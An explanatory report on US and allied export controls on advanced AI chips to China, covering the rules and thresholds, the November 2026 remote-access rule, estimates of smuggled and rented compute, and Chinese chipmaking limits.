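# Export controls on advanced semiconductors and the costs of decoupling in advanced manufacturing

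## What is restricted, and how do the rules work?

The United States and some of its allies use export controls to restrict China's access to the most powerful computer chips, the machines that make them and, since November 2026, large-scale rental of such chips in other countries. The United States began in 2019 with a single company, the telecommunications group Huawei, and extended the restrictions to China's whole advanced chip sector in October 2022. The restricted chips are mostly AI accelerators, processors built for the arithmetic that trains and runs AI models. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), part of the US Commerce Department, writes and enforces the American rules.

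Supporters hope that the controls will hold back Chinese weapons and AI. Critics fear that the controls will reduce sales for the firms that must obey them and lead Chinese industry to learn to do without foreign suppliers. Researchers have measured some of these effects and economists have modelled others, but many claims in the debate are only what interested parties expect. The controls are only one part of decoupling, the wider cutting of trade, investment and research links between two economies.

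### How an AI accelerator is made

Engineers at companies such as Nvidia and AMD, both American, design accelerators with electronic design automation (EDA) software, most of which comes from Synopsys, Cadence and Siemens. Nvidia and AMD don't own chip factories, so they send the finished design file to a foundry, a company that makes chips to other firms' designs. For the leading accelerators, the foundry is almost always TSMC in Taiwan.

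The foundry builds the circuit layer by layer on a silicon disc called a wafer. For each layer, it coats the wafer with a light-sensitive film, projects a pattern onto the film, etches the pattern into the material below and deposits new material on top, with many rounds of cleaning, heating and measuring in between. Each generation of the process, called a process node, has a name in nanometres. A smaller number means denser circuits, though the number long ago stopped measuring any part of the chip.

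Projecting the pattern is the hardest step to copy. Older machines use deep ultraviolet (DUV) light with a wavelength of 193 nanometres. The newest use extreme ultraviolet (EUV) light at 13.5 nanometres, and only ASML, in the Netherlands, sells them. A chipmaker without EUV can still print fine patterns by exposing the same layer several times with a DUV machine. The extra exposures add steps, any of which can spoil the chip, so the yield (the share of chips on a wafer that work) tends to fall.

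A fast processor also needs data faster than ordinary memory can deliver it. Accelerators therefore use high-bandwidth memory (HBM), which consists of stacked memory chips with vertical connections between them. SK Hynix and Samsung in South Korea and Micron in the United States make nearly all of it. In the last stage, packaging, TSMC or a specialist firm mounts the processor and several memory stacks side by side on a base of very fine wiring.

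A single accelerator depends on a handful of firms in five places, and the firms that supply the factories are just as concentrated. *Beyond Chips*, a survey of the controls by the think tank American Action Forum, lists five dominant equipment makers: Applied Materials, Lam Research and KLA in the United States, Tokyo Electron in Japan, and ASML. In 2024 the United States accounted for 41% of the value added in chipmaking equipment, and Europe and Japan for 24% each. Replacing these suppliers takes time as well as money. An EUV machine needs mirrors from the German firm Zeiss and a light source from ASML's subsidiary in California, and a foundry spends years tuning its process around the tools it has. A Chinese toolmaker has to build a comparable machine and then persuade a foundry to retune its process.

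That geography gives the United States leverage but also limits it. American law directly binds American suppliers, but a Dutch or Japanese firm could supply the restricted goods instead unless its own government stops it or the United States finds a way to apply its rules to goods made abroad.

### The legal tools

The Export Administration Regulations, which rest on a 2018 statute, govern American exports of goods with both civilian and military uses. Their simplest tool is the item control. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) keeps a Commerce Control List and gives each entry a code. Advanced AI chips fall under 3A090, and computers that contain them fall under 4A090. Whether an exporter needs a licence for a listed item depends on the destination. The regulations sort countries into groups, and the most important here is Country Group D:5, which consists of the more than twenty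 countries, including China, that are under a US arms embargo.

Exports that require a licence can still be approved. Officials review each application under a stated policy, which can be a presumption of approval, a presumption of denial, or case-by-case review. A change in that policy can open or close a market even if the list of controlled goods stays the same. Between November 2020 and April 2021, BIS reportedly licensed more than $100 billion of exports to two blacklisted companies, Huawei and the foundry SMIC, according to the Congressional Research Service's *U.S. Export Controls and China* (2025).

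An exporter needs a licence to send an organisation on the Entity List goods that an unlisted one could buy freely. The list's weakness is that it covers only the organisations it names. Huawei sold its Honor phone business to a Chinese government consortium in November 2020, and because BIS never listed Honor, the company could resume buying American technology. The Congressional Research Service noted that the memory maker CXMT, which leads China's effort to produce HBM, was still off the list in September 2025. That same month BIS extended the list's restrictions to affiliates of listed firms, but a notice in the Federal Register (2025) suspended the extension from 10 November 2025 until 9 November 2026.

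The United States uses the foreign direct product rule to control goods made abroad. Under this rule, US export law can cover a product that a foreign factory makes with certain American technology, software or equipment, even if the product never enters the United States. Nearly every advanced foundry uses American tools, so the rule can cover nearly every advanced chip. The separate *de minimis* rule covers foreign goods that contain more than a set share of controlled American parts.

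Some controls apply to how an item is used or to what people do. An otherwise unrestricted tool may need a licence if the seller knows that it will go to an advanced chip plant in China, and the October 2022 rules also restricted what American citizens and residents may do to support such plants. Exporters must make enquiries when they see the warning signs, or red flags, that BIS publishes, but the knowledge standard limits how far a firm is liable for what its customer does later.

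### Measuring a chip

An item control needs a number to separate the controlled product from the free one. For AI chips the main number is "total processing performance", or TPP, which BIS's *Implementation of Additional Due Diligence Measures for Advanced Computing Integrated Circuits* (2025) defines as

TPP = 2 × MacTOPS × bit length

MacTOPS is the chip's theoretical peak rate of multiply-accumulate steps (multiply two numbers, add a third), in trillions per second. The formula includes a 2 because the industry counts each step as two operations, so in practice one can multiply the datasheet speed by the number of bits in each value. Halving the bit length roughly doubles the chip's speed, so the product hardly changes and a seller gains nothing by quoting a different precision.

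A second number, performance density, is the TPP divided by the area of the processor in square millimetres. Without it a seller could stay under the limit with small chips and let the buyer combine them. The thresholds for chips meant for data centres are:

| Part of entry 3A090 | TPP | Performance density |
|---|---|---|
| a.1 | 4,800 or more | any |
| a.2 | 1,600 or more | 5.92 or more |
| b.1 | 2,400 to under 4,800 | 1.6 to under 5.92 |
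| b.2 | 1,600 or more | 3.2 to under 5.92 |

Nvidia's H100 performs about 989 trillion 16-bit operations per second on ordinary matrices. (Nvidia often advertises twice that figure, which applies only to matrices in which half the entries are zero.) Multiplying 989 by 16 gives 15,824, more than three times the limit in a.1. For the Chinese market, Nvidia built the H20 on a processor of the same size with much of it disabled. The H20 performs 148 trillion operations per second, which gives 148 × 16 = 2,368. Dividing that by the processor's area of about 814 square millimetres gives a density of 2.9. The H20 is therefore 32 points below the 2,400 threshold and also below the 3.2 density threshold.

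TPP leaves out memory. The H20 moves about 4 terabytes per second to and from its HBM, slightly more than the standard H100, and this bandwidth can matter more than arithmetic speed for running a trained model. Much of the argument about the H20 arises because buyers wanted this bandwidth and the rule didn't measure it.

### From one company to a whole sector

The controls at first applied to particular firms. BIS put Huawei on the Entity List in May 2019, but Huawei could still send its designs to TSMC. In May 2020, BIS therefore expanded the foreign direct product rule to cover any company that used American technology, software or equipment to make chips for Huawei. BIS added SMIC to the list in December 2020, restricting technology for nodes of 10 nanometres and below but leaving older nodes largely unaffected.

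On 7 October 2022 the Biden administration began to control the technology itself, requiring licences for advanced AI chips, for the computers that contain them and for equipment bound for Chinese plants that made advanced logic or memory chips, whoever owned the plant. The rules also applied the foreign direct product rule to advanced computing items. But the original definition covered a chip only if it met both of two conditions: roughly, an arithmetic score of 4,800 and a link to other chips of at least 600 gigabytes per second. Nvidia's A100, which scored 4,992 (312 × 16), met both. Nvidia promptly offered Chinese customers the A800, with the link cut to 400 gigabytes per second, and made the same change to the H100 to produce the H800. The Chinese developer DeepSeek used the H800 for its language model.

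BIS's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023), which took effect on 17 November 2023, removed interconnect speed from the definition of restricted chips and added a test of performance density. It extended the controls to country groups beyond China to catch chips that travel through third countries. It also added a test of corporate nationality, so a Chinese company's subsidiary in Singapore, for example, now needed a licence for the same chips as its parent in Shenzhen. Nvidia responded by designing the H20 to comply with the new limits.

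The United States had also negotiated with Japan and the Netherlands, the other two countries whose firms make the key machines. Japan's controls on 23 kinds of chipmaking equipment took effect in July 2023, and the Dutch controls on advanced DUV machines followed in September. The Dutch firm ASML had never shipped an EUV machine to China because its government withheld the licence. Each country applies its controls under its own laws and at its own discretion, so coverage still differs between them.

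In December 2024, BIS restricted exports of high-bandwidth memory (HBM) to China. This mattered because a Chinese firm that could get a processor made still needed foreign memory to put beside it. BIS also restricted exports to China of equipment for advanced packaging, added 140 organisations to the Entity List, and extended the foreign direct product rule to chipmaking tools made abroad, with exemptions for countries whose own controls matched the American ones.

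In its last days, the Biden administration tried to regulate the worldwide trade in advanced AI chips. BIS's *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025), known as the AI Diffusion Rule, put countries into three tiers. The United States and 18 close partners could trade freely. Most other countries needed licences and faced a cap on total computing power, while China, Russia and North Korea faced a presumption of denial. The rule also controlled the weights of the most advanced closed AI models, which are the numbers that make up a trained model. Industry and several partner governments objected, and in May 2025 the Trump administration announced that it would not enforce the rule.

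### Reversals over the H20 and H200

The second Trump administration has both tightened and loosened controls, sometimes within weeks. In April 2025 it told Nvidia that the H20 needed a licence, although the chip was below the published thresholds. It relented in July, and in August it approved sales of the H20 and AMD's comparable MI308 on terms that gave the US government 15% of the proceeds. The Congressional Research Service noted that these terms could conflict with the Constitution, which forbids taxes on exports, and with the export control statute, which bars BIS from charging fees for licences. Over the same months, BIS told makers of EDA software that they needed licences to sell to China, then withdrew the requirement after China agreed to resume licensing rare earth magnets for American firms. Previously, American officials had customarily refused to trade export controls for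 concessions.

BIS's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026), in force since 15 January 2026, replaced the presumption of denial with case-by-case review for chips below 21,000 TPP and 6,500 gigabytes per second of memory bandwidth. The H200, a version of the H100 with more and faster memory, is far stronger than the H20. It has the same TPP as the H100, so it falls well within the limits, but Nvidia's next generation, Blackwell, does not qualify.

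Exports must meet several conditions. Shipments of a product to China and Macau may not exceed half of what its maker has shipped to customers in the United States. The exporter must certify that the sale will not delay American orders or divert foundry capacity from American buyers. An independent American laboratory must test samples in the United States before the chips leave the country. The buyer must screen its own customers, and the application must list remote users linked to China and seven other places.

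The H200 rule's more lenient licensing policy covers only exports from the United States to users inside China and Macau. The presumption of denial remained for Chinese companies' data centres in third countries, so a firm in Shanghai could hope for a licence to install H200s at home while its subsidiary in Malaysia could not. Some exporters had assumed that such subsidiaries could buy advanced chips without a licence because the diffusion rule was not being enforced. On 31 May 2026, BIS (2026) issued guidance that the licence requirement predated the diffusion rule and still applied. Crowell & Moring's *BIS Confirms Advanced Chip License Requirements Extend to D:5 and Macau-Headquartered Entities* (2026) traces this position to November 2023.

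### The rule of 19 November 2026

These rules did not stop Chinese companies from renting access to restricted chips. In 2009 BIS issued an opinion that providing computing power over a network was not an export, since no goods or code changed hands, and it confirmed this in 2014. The law firm alert *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026) concludes that a data centre abroad could therefore legally rent Chinese customers the use of chips that were illegal to ship to them.

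BIS (2026) announced the rule that closed this route as "written by and at the direction of" the Treasury and the National Security Council, which is unusual. The rule took effect when it was published on 19 November 2026, and the public can comment until 19 January 2027.

Its central provision still regulates chips, and restricts compute rental by controlling the supply of chips to data centres. As Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) explains, anyone who exports, re-exports or transfers advanced AI chips anywhere in the world now needs a licence if they know that the chips will go into a data centre that provides "significant" compute to companies from D:5 countries or Macau. A company is covered if it or its ultimate parent has its headquarters in one of these places. Compute is "significant" if it exceeds 12 million TPP in aggregate, which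 by the calculation above is about 760 H100s, a modest cluster for a company that trains large models.

The threshold applies to the combined total across "linked" data centres, which pool their resources over a network, so an operator cannot avoid it by splitting the work among buildings. The requirement also applies if an operator installs chips for one purpose and later lets Chinese customers use them above the threshold, even if the operator took no part in the original sale. Operators cannot use the *de minimis* rule to avoid the requirement. Data centres that already served such customers have until 17 February 2027, 90 days after the effective date, to obtain a licence or "face future export restrictions". The recommendation systems of online shops and social media companies are exempt. Morrison Foerster also warns that BIS makes "contestable" assertions in the rule about whether some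 earlier rental arrangements were lawful, which leaves operators unsure about both past and future arrangements.

The second part of the rule adds a licence requirement for advanced chips bound for Brazil, Singapore, Malaysia, Thailand and Indonesia, all of which the Commerce Department considers to carry "a higher-than-normal risk of diversion". *US curbs China's remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres* (Stan, 2026) reports that buyers with American headquarters are exempt as long as the exporter files monthly reports. An American cloud company building in Malaysia therefore has an advantage over a Malaysian one. Countries that tolerate evasion may face import restrictions or further licence rules.

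The third part tightens checks on foundries. A foundry cannot easily tell what a customer's chip is for, and Huawei had used other design firms as fronts to have its Ascend accelerators made at TSMC. Since early 2025 BIS has therefore put the burden of proof on the manufacturer. A foundry or packaging company must presume that an advanced logic chip, broadly one made at the 16/14-nanometre node or below, is a controlled accelerator. Under the BIS text of that year it could rebut the presumption in one of three ways:

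- a designer that BIS had approved or authorised vouched for the chip's performance;
- the foundry packaged the chip itself, outside China and the other embargoed countries, and attested that it held fewer than 30 billion transistors;
- an approved packaging company gave the same attestation.

For comparison, an H100 has 80 billion transistors. The new rule leaves fewer routes for chips from designers without approved or authorised status, depending on where the designer or its parent is based.

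The November rule formally repeals most of the AI Diffusion Rule, including the control on model weights, but keeps the worldwide reach of the foreign direct product rule for advanced chips. Judging how much compute Chinese firms had been renting, and what they lose, requires evidence on supply and on AI development.

### What Congress has added so far

The rules described above are regulations that an administration can rewrite, as the H20 affair showed. Congress is now trying to write parts of them into law. On 8 December 2026 a senior House Republican released the text of the annual defence bill, the U.S. House of Representatives' *Michael D. Rogers National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027* (2026). The bill contains three chip measures, according to Shepardson and Freifeld's *US House set to consider defense bill with new China chip restrictions* (2026). One would give Congress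 power over exports of advanced chips. Another would require companies to track their chips to prevent smuggling. The third, the MATCH Act, would press allies to restrict more sales of chipmaking equipment to China.

Chris McGuire, who worked on the National Security Council under President Biden, said the defence bill would ban exports of Blackwell chips to China for 18 months and oblige the Commerce Department to require licences for remote access. He added that its drafters had softened the MATCH Act, though it would still end the use of American technology in several advanced tools that suppliers may currently sell to China. The House had not yet voted when the bill was released, but a vote was possible that week. The bill's chances of passing look good. *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* (Faisal, 2026) reported that Tim Scott, the last committee chairman whose consent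 the chip measures needed, gave it on 3 December, and Congress has passed a defence bill every year for more than half a century.

### What the governments say they want

The official purpose has widened over time. In its 2023 rule, BIS justified the controls by citing China's military modernisation and surveillance, saying that advanced chips help to design weapons of mass destruction and other advanced weapons, directly or through AI models. The agency described a "calibrated approach" that would avoid undue interference with commercial trade. Yet in September 2022, shortly before the first of these rules, Biden's national security adviser, Jake Sullivan, had already said that the United States must keep "as large of a lead as possible" in such technologies. Because that goal is relative, China's civilian progress counts against it as much as its military progress does.

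By November 2026 the regulation itself stated the broader goal. *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad* (Johnson, 2026) quotes the rule's purpose as undermining the ability of companies from countries of concern to train advanced "Super Intelligence" models on American chips. The quoted sentence does not distinguish between military and civilian developers. John Moolenaar, chairman of the House committee on China, said in the Select Committee on the CCP's *Commerce Rule Closes Loophole China Was Exploiting* (2026) that the rule would "help protect America's lead in the AI race". The January 2026 rule had also cited American leadership, but as a reason to sell more.

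The allies have been more reserved about their aims. The Dutch government said it wanted to keep its goods out of foreign weapons, avoid long-term dependence and preserve Dutch technological leadership. Japan said its rules were not aimed at any particular country. In 2014, well before any of these controls, China set a goal of having a world-leading chip industry by 2030, so not every later step towards self-reliance is a reaction to them.

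Whether a control counts as a success depends largely on which aim one judges it by. It could keep the best chips out of weapons laboratories and still fail to preserve a commercial lead, or the reverse.

### Targeted controls and blunt decoupling

Targeted controls restrict specific items, users or uses, while blunt decoupling covers whole sectors. The chip controls were fairly targeted at first, and China still has access to older process nodes, many materials, open-source technology, joint research and staff training. American firms exported $4.2 billion of chipmaking equipment directly to China in 2024, down from $6.8 billion in 2021, according to census figures in the Congressional Research Service report. The defence bill that contains the chip measures also proposes a blunt restriction. It would ban Chinese vehicles from the United States until at least 2042, regardless of what is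 in them or who buys them.

The chip rules have gradually come to cover more companies and places. A company can now fall under them because of where its parent is headquartered, and a data centre in Brazil because of its location. The rules' complexity widens their effect further in practice. One commenter on the October 2022 rules told BIS that only a small group of specialists could fully understand them, and that other firms would "over-comply" and refuse legal sales. BIS disagreed that the rules required specialists but simplified the text, though the November 2026 rule is 132 pages long.

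## How much advanced computing power still reaches Chinese firms?

At the end of 2025, Chinese firms had access to computing power equivalent to about 2.8 million Nvidia H100 chips, or about 14% of the AI compute that the leading chip designers had sold worldwide. This is the central estimate from Aqib Zakaria's detailed count in the first part of ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?*, which gives a wide range of 1.8 million to 4.8 million. Slightly more than half of the central estimate consists of smuggled chips and chips rented abroad, which are the hardest to count.

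Zakaria's total is the sum of four channels:

compute available = domestic production + legal imports + smuggled chips + capacity rented abroad

Estimating the total computing power that reaches Chinese firms requires a common unit, because chips differ greatly in speed. Analysts mostly use the H100-equivalent (H100e), which is a chip's peak rate of 8-bit arithmetic divided by that of an H100. An H20 counts as 0.15, and a B200, from Nvidia's Blackwell generation, counts as about 2.5. Like the TPP measure in the export rules, the unit ignores memory, so it undervalues the H20 for running trained models. It probably overvalues Huawei's chips, because their less mature software leaves more of the peak speed unused.

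| Channel | Central estimate (H100e) | Range | Main evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Domestic production | 904,000 | 560,000 to 1.1 million | company reports, estimated shipments |
| Legal imports | 460,000 | 395,000 to 570,000 | sellers' financial filings |
| Smuggled chips | 452,000 | 194,000 to 1.3 million | simulation based on reported cases |
| Rented abroad | 1,026,000 | 600,000 to 1.8 million | simulation based on known data centres |

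Zakaria used Monte Carlo simulations to estimate smuggling and rental. He gave each uncertain quantity a range, drew random values from those ranges many thousands of times and looked at the spread of the totals. The results depend heavily on the ranges he chose. His median for 2025 alone rose from 240,000 H100e to 312,000 after news of a single large smuggling case.

### Chips made in China

Huawei accounts for more than three quarters of the domestic total, with about 600,000 Ascend 910B chips and 650,000 of the stronger 910C. Alibaba's chip unit, T-Head, has sold an estimated 470,000 chips, but they are so much weaker that they add only 70,500 H100e.

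Some of this supply is only partly domestic. TSMC illicitly made nearly three million Ascend processor dies (the pieces of silicon that do the arithmetic) for Huawei in 2023 and 2024, according to McGuire's *China's AI Chip Deficit*, an analysis for the Council on Foreign Relations. A 910C contains two such dies and a 910B contains one, so the chips in Zakaria's count needed about 1.9 million dies, all of which TSMC could in principle have made.

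Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI hardware, estimates that Huawei will produce 1.5 million chips in 2026, equivalent in computing power to 880,000 Nvidia H100s. That would nearly double the domestic total in a year. But Nvidia will ship the equivalent of about 23 million H100s in 2026, more than all the leading designers combined had sold by the end of 2025. China's stock of computing power can therefore grow quickly while its share of the world's total falls.

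### Legal imports and Beijing's limits

Legal imports are the best-documented channel, since Nvidia and AMD are public companies. H20s make up about half of the total. Chinese customers bought roughly 1.5 million of them before the United States imposed a licence requirement in April 2025.

Sales of the H200 could have made this the largest channel. McGuire calculated in December 2025 that if Nvidia exported three million H200s to China in 2026, China would gain more computing power that year than its own factories could make until 2028 or 2029. To avoid overstating the effect, he assumed that Huawei would make two million chips in 2026 and four million in 2027, double his median projection. An H200 counts as one H100e, so three million would also have exceeded Zakaria's total.

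The three million figure was an assumption, and the licensing policy of January 2026 soon made it unattainable. The policy capped shipments to China at half of those to the United States, so Nvidia would first have had to sell six million H200s in the United States. Epoch AI estimates that Nvidia sold 4.5 million AI chips of all types worldwide in 2025.

Few H200s have reached mainland China. In July 2026 Jeffrey Kessler, who heads BIS, told Congress that there had been "minimal exports" of the chips to China, according to AsiaOne's *US official says Nvidia has begun shipping powerful H200 AI chips* (2026). Reuters' *Nvidia H200 Chips Reach China in Small Shipments* (2026) reported that ByteDance and Tencent had each received about 10,000 by mid-August. Together that is less than 1% of McGuire's three million. In early November about 600,000 more were in Hong Kong awaiting shipment to the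 mainland, according to two people familiar with the matter cited in AsiaOne's *Nvidia chips pile up in Hong Kong as China withholds import approval* (2026). That stockpile has more computing power than all of China's earlier legal imports combined.

China's own government is now limiting imports of US AI chips. It restricted imports of the H20 after the United States lifted its ban on that chip in July 2025, and it now approves H200 imports case by case. *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses* (James, 2026) reports that US licences allow each company up to 100,000 chips, but that each buyer must keep most of its allowance outside the mainland.

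McGuire thought that Beijing's refusal of the H20 was "almost certainly a negotiating tactic" to obtain better chips. That explanation looks weaker a year later, because the United States has offered a chip with more than six times the H20's processing power and Beijing still admits it only in small batches. Officials may be waiting for Blackwell, but a real wish to depend less on American technology would explain this at least as well.

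Chinese firms themselves seem to want the chips. By late October, a mainland quote for a server with eight H200s was roughly triple its level a year earlier, according to EconoTimes' *Hong Kong H200 Inventory Awaits Shipment*. This is only one asking price, from a minor outlet, but it is consistent with a shortage.

### Smuggling and enforcement

The Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, estimated that smugglers brought about 140,000 chips into China in 2024, with a range of about 20,000 to 800,000. CNAS's *Countering AI Chip Smuggling Has Become a National Security Priority* concludes that smuggling on this scale "significantly undermines" American efforts to restrict China's access to advanced AI. Zakaria based his figure on this estimate.

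Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) gives a higher total of 660,000 H100e by the end of 2025, with a 90% range of 290,000 to 1.6 million. Epoch estimated this total in two ways. It first added up every publicly alleged case of chips diverted on their way to legitimate buyers, which came to almost 300,000 H100e. It then lowered this figure to account for allegations that might be false and raised it to account for undetected cases, which gave a median of 530,000. For the second estimate, Epoch multiplied the number of Chinese grey-market sellers that journalists had found by the likely volume per seller, and allowed for buyers who did not use these sellers, which gave 700,000.

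The most important input is the detection rate, the share of diversion that is discovered. Epoch AI's central assumption is 25%, partly because that is roughly the rate for tax evasion. The comparison is reasonable, but it isn't evidence about chips. Across the range of 10% to 80%, the estimated total varies by a factor of eight.

Two cases make up nearly 90% of the alleged volume, and no court has ruled on either. In the larger one, US prosecutors accuse employees of the server maker Supermicro of diverting servers worth $2.5 billion, or about 141,000 H100e, to a front company. In the indictment, prosecutors explicitly trace only $510 million of this to China, though they say most of the servers went there.

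The second case is Megaspeed, a cloud company in Singapore. It imported at least 136,000 Nvidia processors, worth at least $4.6 billion, between its founding in 2023 and November 2025. Nvidia found about 86,000 at the company's sites. The missing 50,000 would provide about 111,000 H100e of computing power, but they may not be in China, and the low end of Epoch AI's range for this case is zero.

Later evidence mostly suggests a higher figure. China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, but Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of server exports to China (Juniewicz, *Trade data consistent with $3B of chips smuggled to China via Malaysia*). At the price per unit of compute in the Supermicro case, the difference would buy roughly 180,000 H100e, some of which may overlap with the known cases. *Covert Compute* (Kondi, 2026) uses Chinese government records and Southeast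 Asian trade data to show that restricted Nvidia chips were still reaching China.

The highest figure comes from the chip research firm SemiAnalysis, whose *No Red Flags* (Nanos, Patel and Sherman, 2026) reports that more than 1.5 gigawatts of restricted Nvidia chips ended up in China. If an H100 draws about 1.4 kilowatts, including its share of server and cooling power, that is over a million H100s. The total in H100e would be higher if many of the chips are newer. SemiAnalysis's figure is well above Epoch AI's median, although it may also cover most of another year.

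American enforcement has been slow. In the Supermicro case, BIS stopped shipments to the front company long before prosecutors made their accusations public. *Recursive Self-Denial*, from the research firm Rhodium Group, summarises press reports that the Commerce Department paused its investigation of Megaspeed after Nvidia's general counsel contacted BIS. The department left Megaspeed off the Entity List for months, then listed it and six other Southeast Asian organisations on 23 November 2026, after leaks about a personal relationship between a Megaspeed executive and Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang. Newsweek reported in December 2026 that, according to a Justice Department official, the department had no evidence of wrongdoing by Huang or Nvidia.

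The United States also has to act before the chips arrive, because selling them inside China is legal there.

### Capacity rented abroad

Rental is the largest and least certain channel in Zakaria's count. He began with data centres that Chinese companies are known to use. The most important is a ByteDance project with the American cloud company Oracle in Johor, Malaysia. He then added ranges for facilities elsewhere and multiplied the result to allow for unreported deals.

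King (2026), in *How much US compute is China renting from the cloud?*, estimated upper and lower limits instead. She started with the roughly 20 million H100e of advanced chips sold by the end of 2025. Subtracting sales to China and to companies that do not rent out chips left about 16 million, and subtracting the capacity that American AI developers use left about 11 million. A further correction for other buyers brought the upper limit to 9 million. Her lower limit, 670,000, includes only what journalists and companies have reported. King thinks the true figure is probably near the lower limit, which would put it towards the bottom of Zakaria's range.

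Individual deals can be large. In December 2025 Tencent agreed to pay a Japanese cloud provider $1.2 billion for access to 15,000 B200s, according to the Carnegie Endowment (2026). That is equivalent to about 37,500 H100s, nearly fifty times the licensing threshold in the November 2026 rule.

Chinese firms can probably train large models on chips rented abroad. The Carnegie Endowment reports that Alibaba and ByteDance have used Southeast Asian data centres to train their latest language models. Zakaria doubts that this is feasible because of the delay in sending data to and from China, but training requires fast links between the chips inside a data centre, and the distance to the engineers matters much less. Chinese restrictions on sending users' data abroad may be a bigger obstacle than the delay.

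Much of this capacity is under contract for five to seven years. How much of it Chinese firms keep will depend on the licences that data centres obtain under the November rule. Cloud providers don't publish how much they rent to Chinese customers, and King knows of none that tells the US government.

### Why the estimates diverge

Published estimates of the American lead in computing power range from five times to more than twenty times. Much of the variation comes from what the analysts count.

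Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI*, which counts chips by location, uses customs records to estimate that 72% of the AI compute produced since 2022 has ended up in the United States and about 10% in China, a ratio of about seven to one. Zakaria's count closely agrees, with the three channels that put chips inside China adding up to 1.8 million H100e, or 9% of the world total. Including rented capacity raises China's share to 14% and reduces the American lead to about five to one.

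The United States has a much larger lead when computing power is counted by owner, because American companies own data centres in many countries. Five American companies held 71% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, according to Epoch AI. King estimates that China will own less than 5% as much computing power as the United States in 2026.

The gap in annual production is even bigger. Epoch AI's figures for 2026 imply that Nvidia will produce about 26 times as much computing power as Huawei. This ratio is a poor measure of what Chinese firms can use today, because it leaves out older chips, imports and rentals.

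Chinese figures for computing power are hard to reconcile even with each other. Tao (2025), in *China's AI compute centers*, cites a figure from a Chinese industry conference of 788 exaflops of 16-bit computing power in June 2025. At the H100's 989 trillion operations per second, that would be about 800,000 H100e. The market research firm IDC expected 1,037 exaflops by the end of 2025. A reader of Zakaria's article pointed to an official speech that gives 1,590 exaflops for the end of 2025, which would be about 1.6 million H100e if it also refers to 16-bit arithmetic. The speech's figure is close to Zakaria's total for chips inside China, but it is about twice the June figure from six months earlier, which suggests that the two Chinese totals do not cover the same things.

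In the second part of ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?*, Nick Corvino tried to check Zakaria's total by estimating demand. He estimated that running AI models for Chinese users would keep 237,000 H100e busy around the clock. If chips are in use 55% of the time, that work would require 431,000 H100e, and training would require another 128,000. He then assumed that only 20% of China's acquired chips are at work at any moment, since others are in transit, in reserve or idle between training runs. Dividing the combined 559,000 by 20% gives 2.8 million, almost exactly Zakaria's total.

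The agreement is weaker evidence than it seems, because Corvino's last step divides the total by 20%, a figure he based largely on conversations. His estimate would be 1.9 million with 30% and 5.6 million with 10%.

These totals don't measure how much computing power a single developer can use. Understanding AI's *A big lesson of my China visit* cites an estimate that OpenAI has about as much computing power as the whole Chinese AI industry. Huawei's data centre at Horinger in Inner Mongolia has about 7% of the capacity of the world's largest AI data centre, Colossus 2 in Tennessee, according to Epoch AI.

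### What closing the channels would change

In December 2026 Rhodium Group modelled two scenarios for American policy. In the transactional scenario, the Trump administration lets Chinese firms rent American chips through the large American cloud companies. In the strict scenario, the United States enforces its limits on remote access, stops smuggling and withdraws the H200 licences. The table gives the computing power installed in the United States as a multiple of what is available to Chinese firms.

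| Scenario | 2027 | 2030, if Chinese chip production grows slowly | 2030, if it grows quickly |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transactional | 7 | 5 | 3 |
| Strict enforcement | 12 | 17 | 5 |

Rhodium Group considers a muddled path between the two more likely than either, partly because American officials worry about Chinese retaliation.

In the model, the American stock of computing power in 2027 would be 6 times the Chinese stock without strict enforcement and 12 times with it. If the American stock were the same in both cases, enforcement would halve the Chinese stock, so smuggling, uncontrolled rental and H200 imports would supply half of China's computing power without it. The share would be slightly lower, about 46%, if the chips that Chinese firms lost went to American data centres, because the American stock would also grow.

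In Zakaria's count, smuggling and rental make up 52% of the total, which roughly matches the estimate that strict enforcement would halve China's computing power in 2027. The match is partly luck, because his figures are for the end of 2025 and include no H200s, and because enforcement cannot remove smuggled chips that are already in China. For the estimate to hold, most of what enforcement blocks would have to be rented capacity or chips that had not yet arrived.

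If the American stock in 2030 is set at 100 in every scenario, Chinese firms have 20 or 33 units in the transactional scenario, depending on domestic production, and about 6 or 20 under strict enforcement. Closing the channels reduces their stock by 13 or 14 units, and rapid growth in domestic production adds about the same amount. These numbers are rough because Rhodium Group rounds its ratios and the American stock may differ between scenarios. But they suggest that by 2030 China could make up for the loss of nearly all foreign supply if its chipmakers expand as fast as the optimistic case assumes.

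## Have the controls slowed Chinese chipmaking?

How fast China can expand its own supply of AI chips depends mainly on the foundry SMIC, the main Chinese maker of advanced processors, and the memory maker CXMT. Both have kept improving under the controls but remain years behind their foreign rivals, and each advance is expensive for SMIC because it has no EUV machines.

### Printing fine lines with older machines

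The spacing of the lines that a lithography machine can print depends on its light and its lens:

smallest pitch = 2 × k₁ × wavelength / NA

The pitch is the distance from one line to the next. NA, the numerical aperture, measures how wide a cone of light the lens can focus, and k₁ reflects the quality of the process and cannot fall below 0.25. The best DUV machines use a wavelength of 193 nanometres and an NA of 1.35, which gives a minimum pitch of 72 nanometres in theory and about 80 in practice. A standard EUV machine, with a wavelength of 13.5 nanometres and an NA of 0.33, has a theoretical minimum of 20 nanometres.

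The finest wires in SMIC's newest process, N+3, are only 32.5 nanometres apart. A foundry can reach such spacings with DUV by splitting a pattern between several masks and exposing the layer once for each, so that the lines interleave. But if one exposure lands a few nanometres out of place, wires touch or break. For its finest lines SMIC therefore appears to use self-aligned quadruple patterning, in which one exposure fixes the position of all the lines:

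1. The foundry prints temporary lines at a spacing that the machine can manage, such as 128 nanometres.
2. It coats them with a thin film, then etches the film away everywhere except on the sides of the lines.
3. It removes the temporary lines. Two thin walls of film remain for each one, so the spacing is now 64 nanometres.
4. It repeats the coating and etching on these walls, which brings the spacing down to 32 nanometres.

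Further exposures then cut the lines into separate pieces. The losses from extra steps compound. For example, if 40 extra steps each left 99% of the chips intact, only 67% would survive all of them.

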